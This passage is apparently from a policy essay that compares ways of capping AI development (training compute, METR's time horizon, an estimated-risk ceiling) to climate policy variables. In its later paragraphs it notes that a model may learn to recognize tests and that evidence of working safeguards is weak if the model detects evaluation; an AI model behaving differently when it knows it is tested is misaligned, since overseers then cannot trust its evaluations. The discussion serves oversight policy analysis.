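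Temperature is a good variable for climate policy because everyone can measure it, no country can fake it, and ice sheets respond to it directly. No measure of AI has all three properties. Computing power is the easiest to monitor, and most of the rules that Gan compares act on it. But Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Computing power is more like emissions than temperature, since regulators can restrict it. But the same amount of computing yields more capability over time, as if each ton of carbon dioxide warmed the planet more every year.

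METR's time horizon is closer to what people mean by capability, but it is hard to measure for the strongest models and covers mainly software tasks. Dangerous abilities may also develop at different rates. A model could become good at recognizing tests before or after it becomes good at hacking, and an alignment threshold might depend on either or both. Because training matters as well as capability, two models with the same score on even a perfect measure of capability could be at different distances from danger.

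The AI Futures Project's ceiling limits the estimated risk directly, so it doesn't require choosing a scale. But outside assessors must estimate that risk for each company every month, which is harder than choosing a scale. A comparable climate policy would ask governments to cap the probability of an ice sheet's collapse without being able to measure temperature.

A more workable limit might use several measures and stop development when any one of them reaches its cap. Gaming one measure would then achieve less, but there would be more unnecessary stops. Labs would still need to show that their safeguards worked before continuing, and that evidence is weak if the model can detect when it is being tested.
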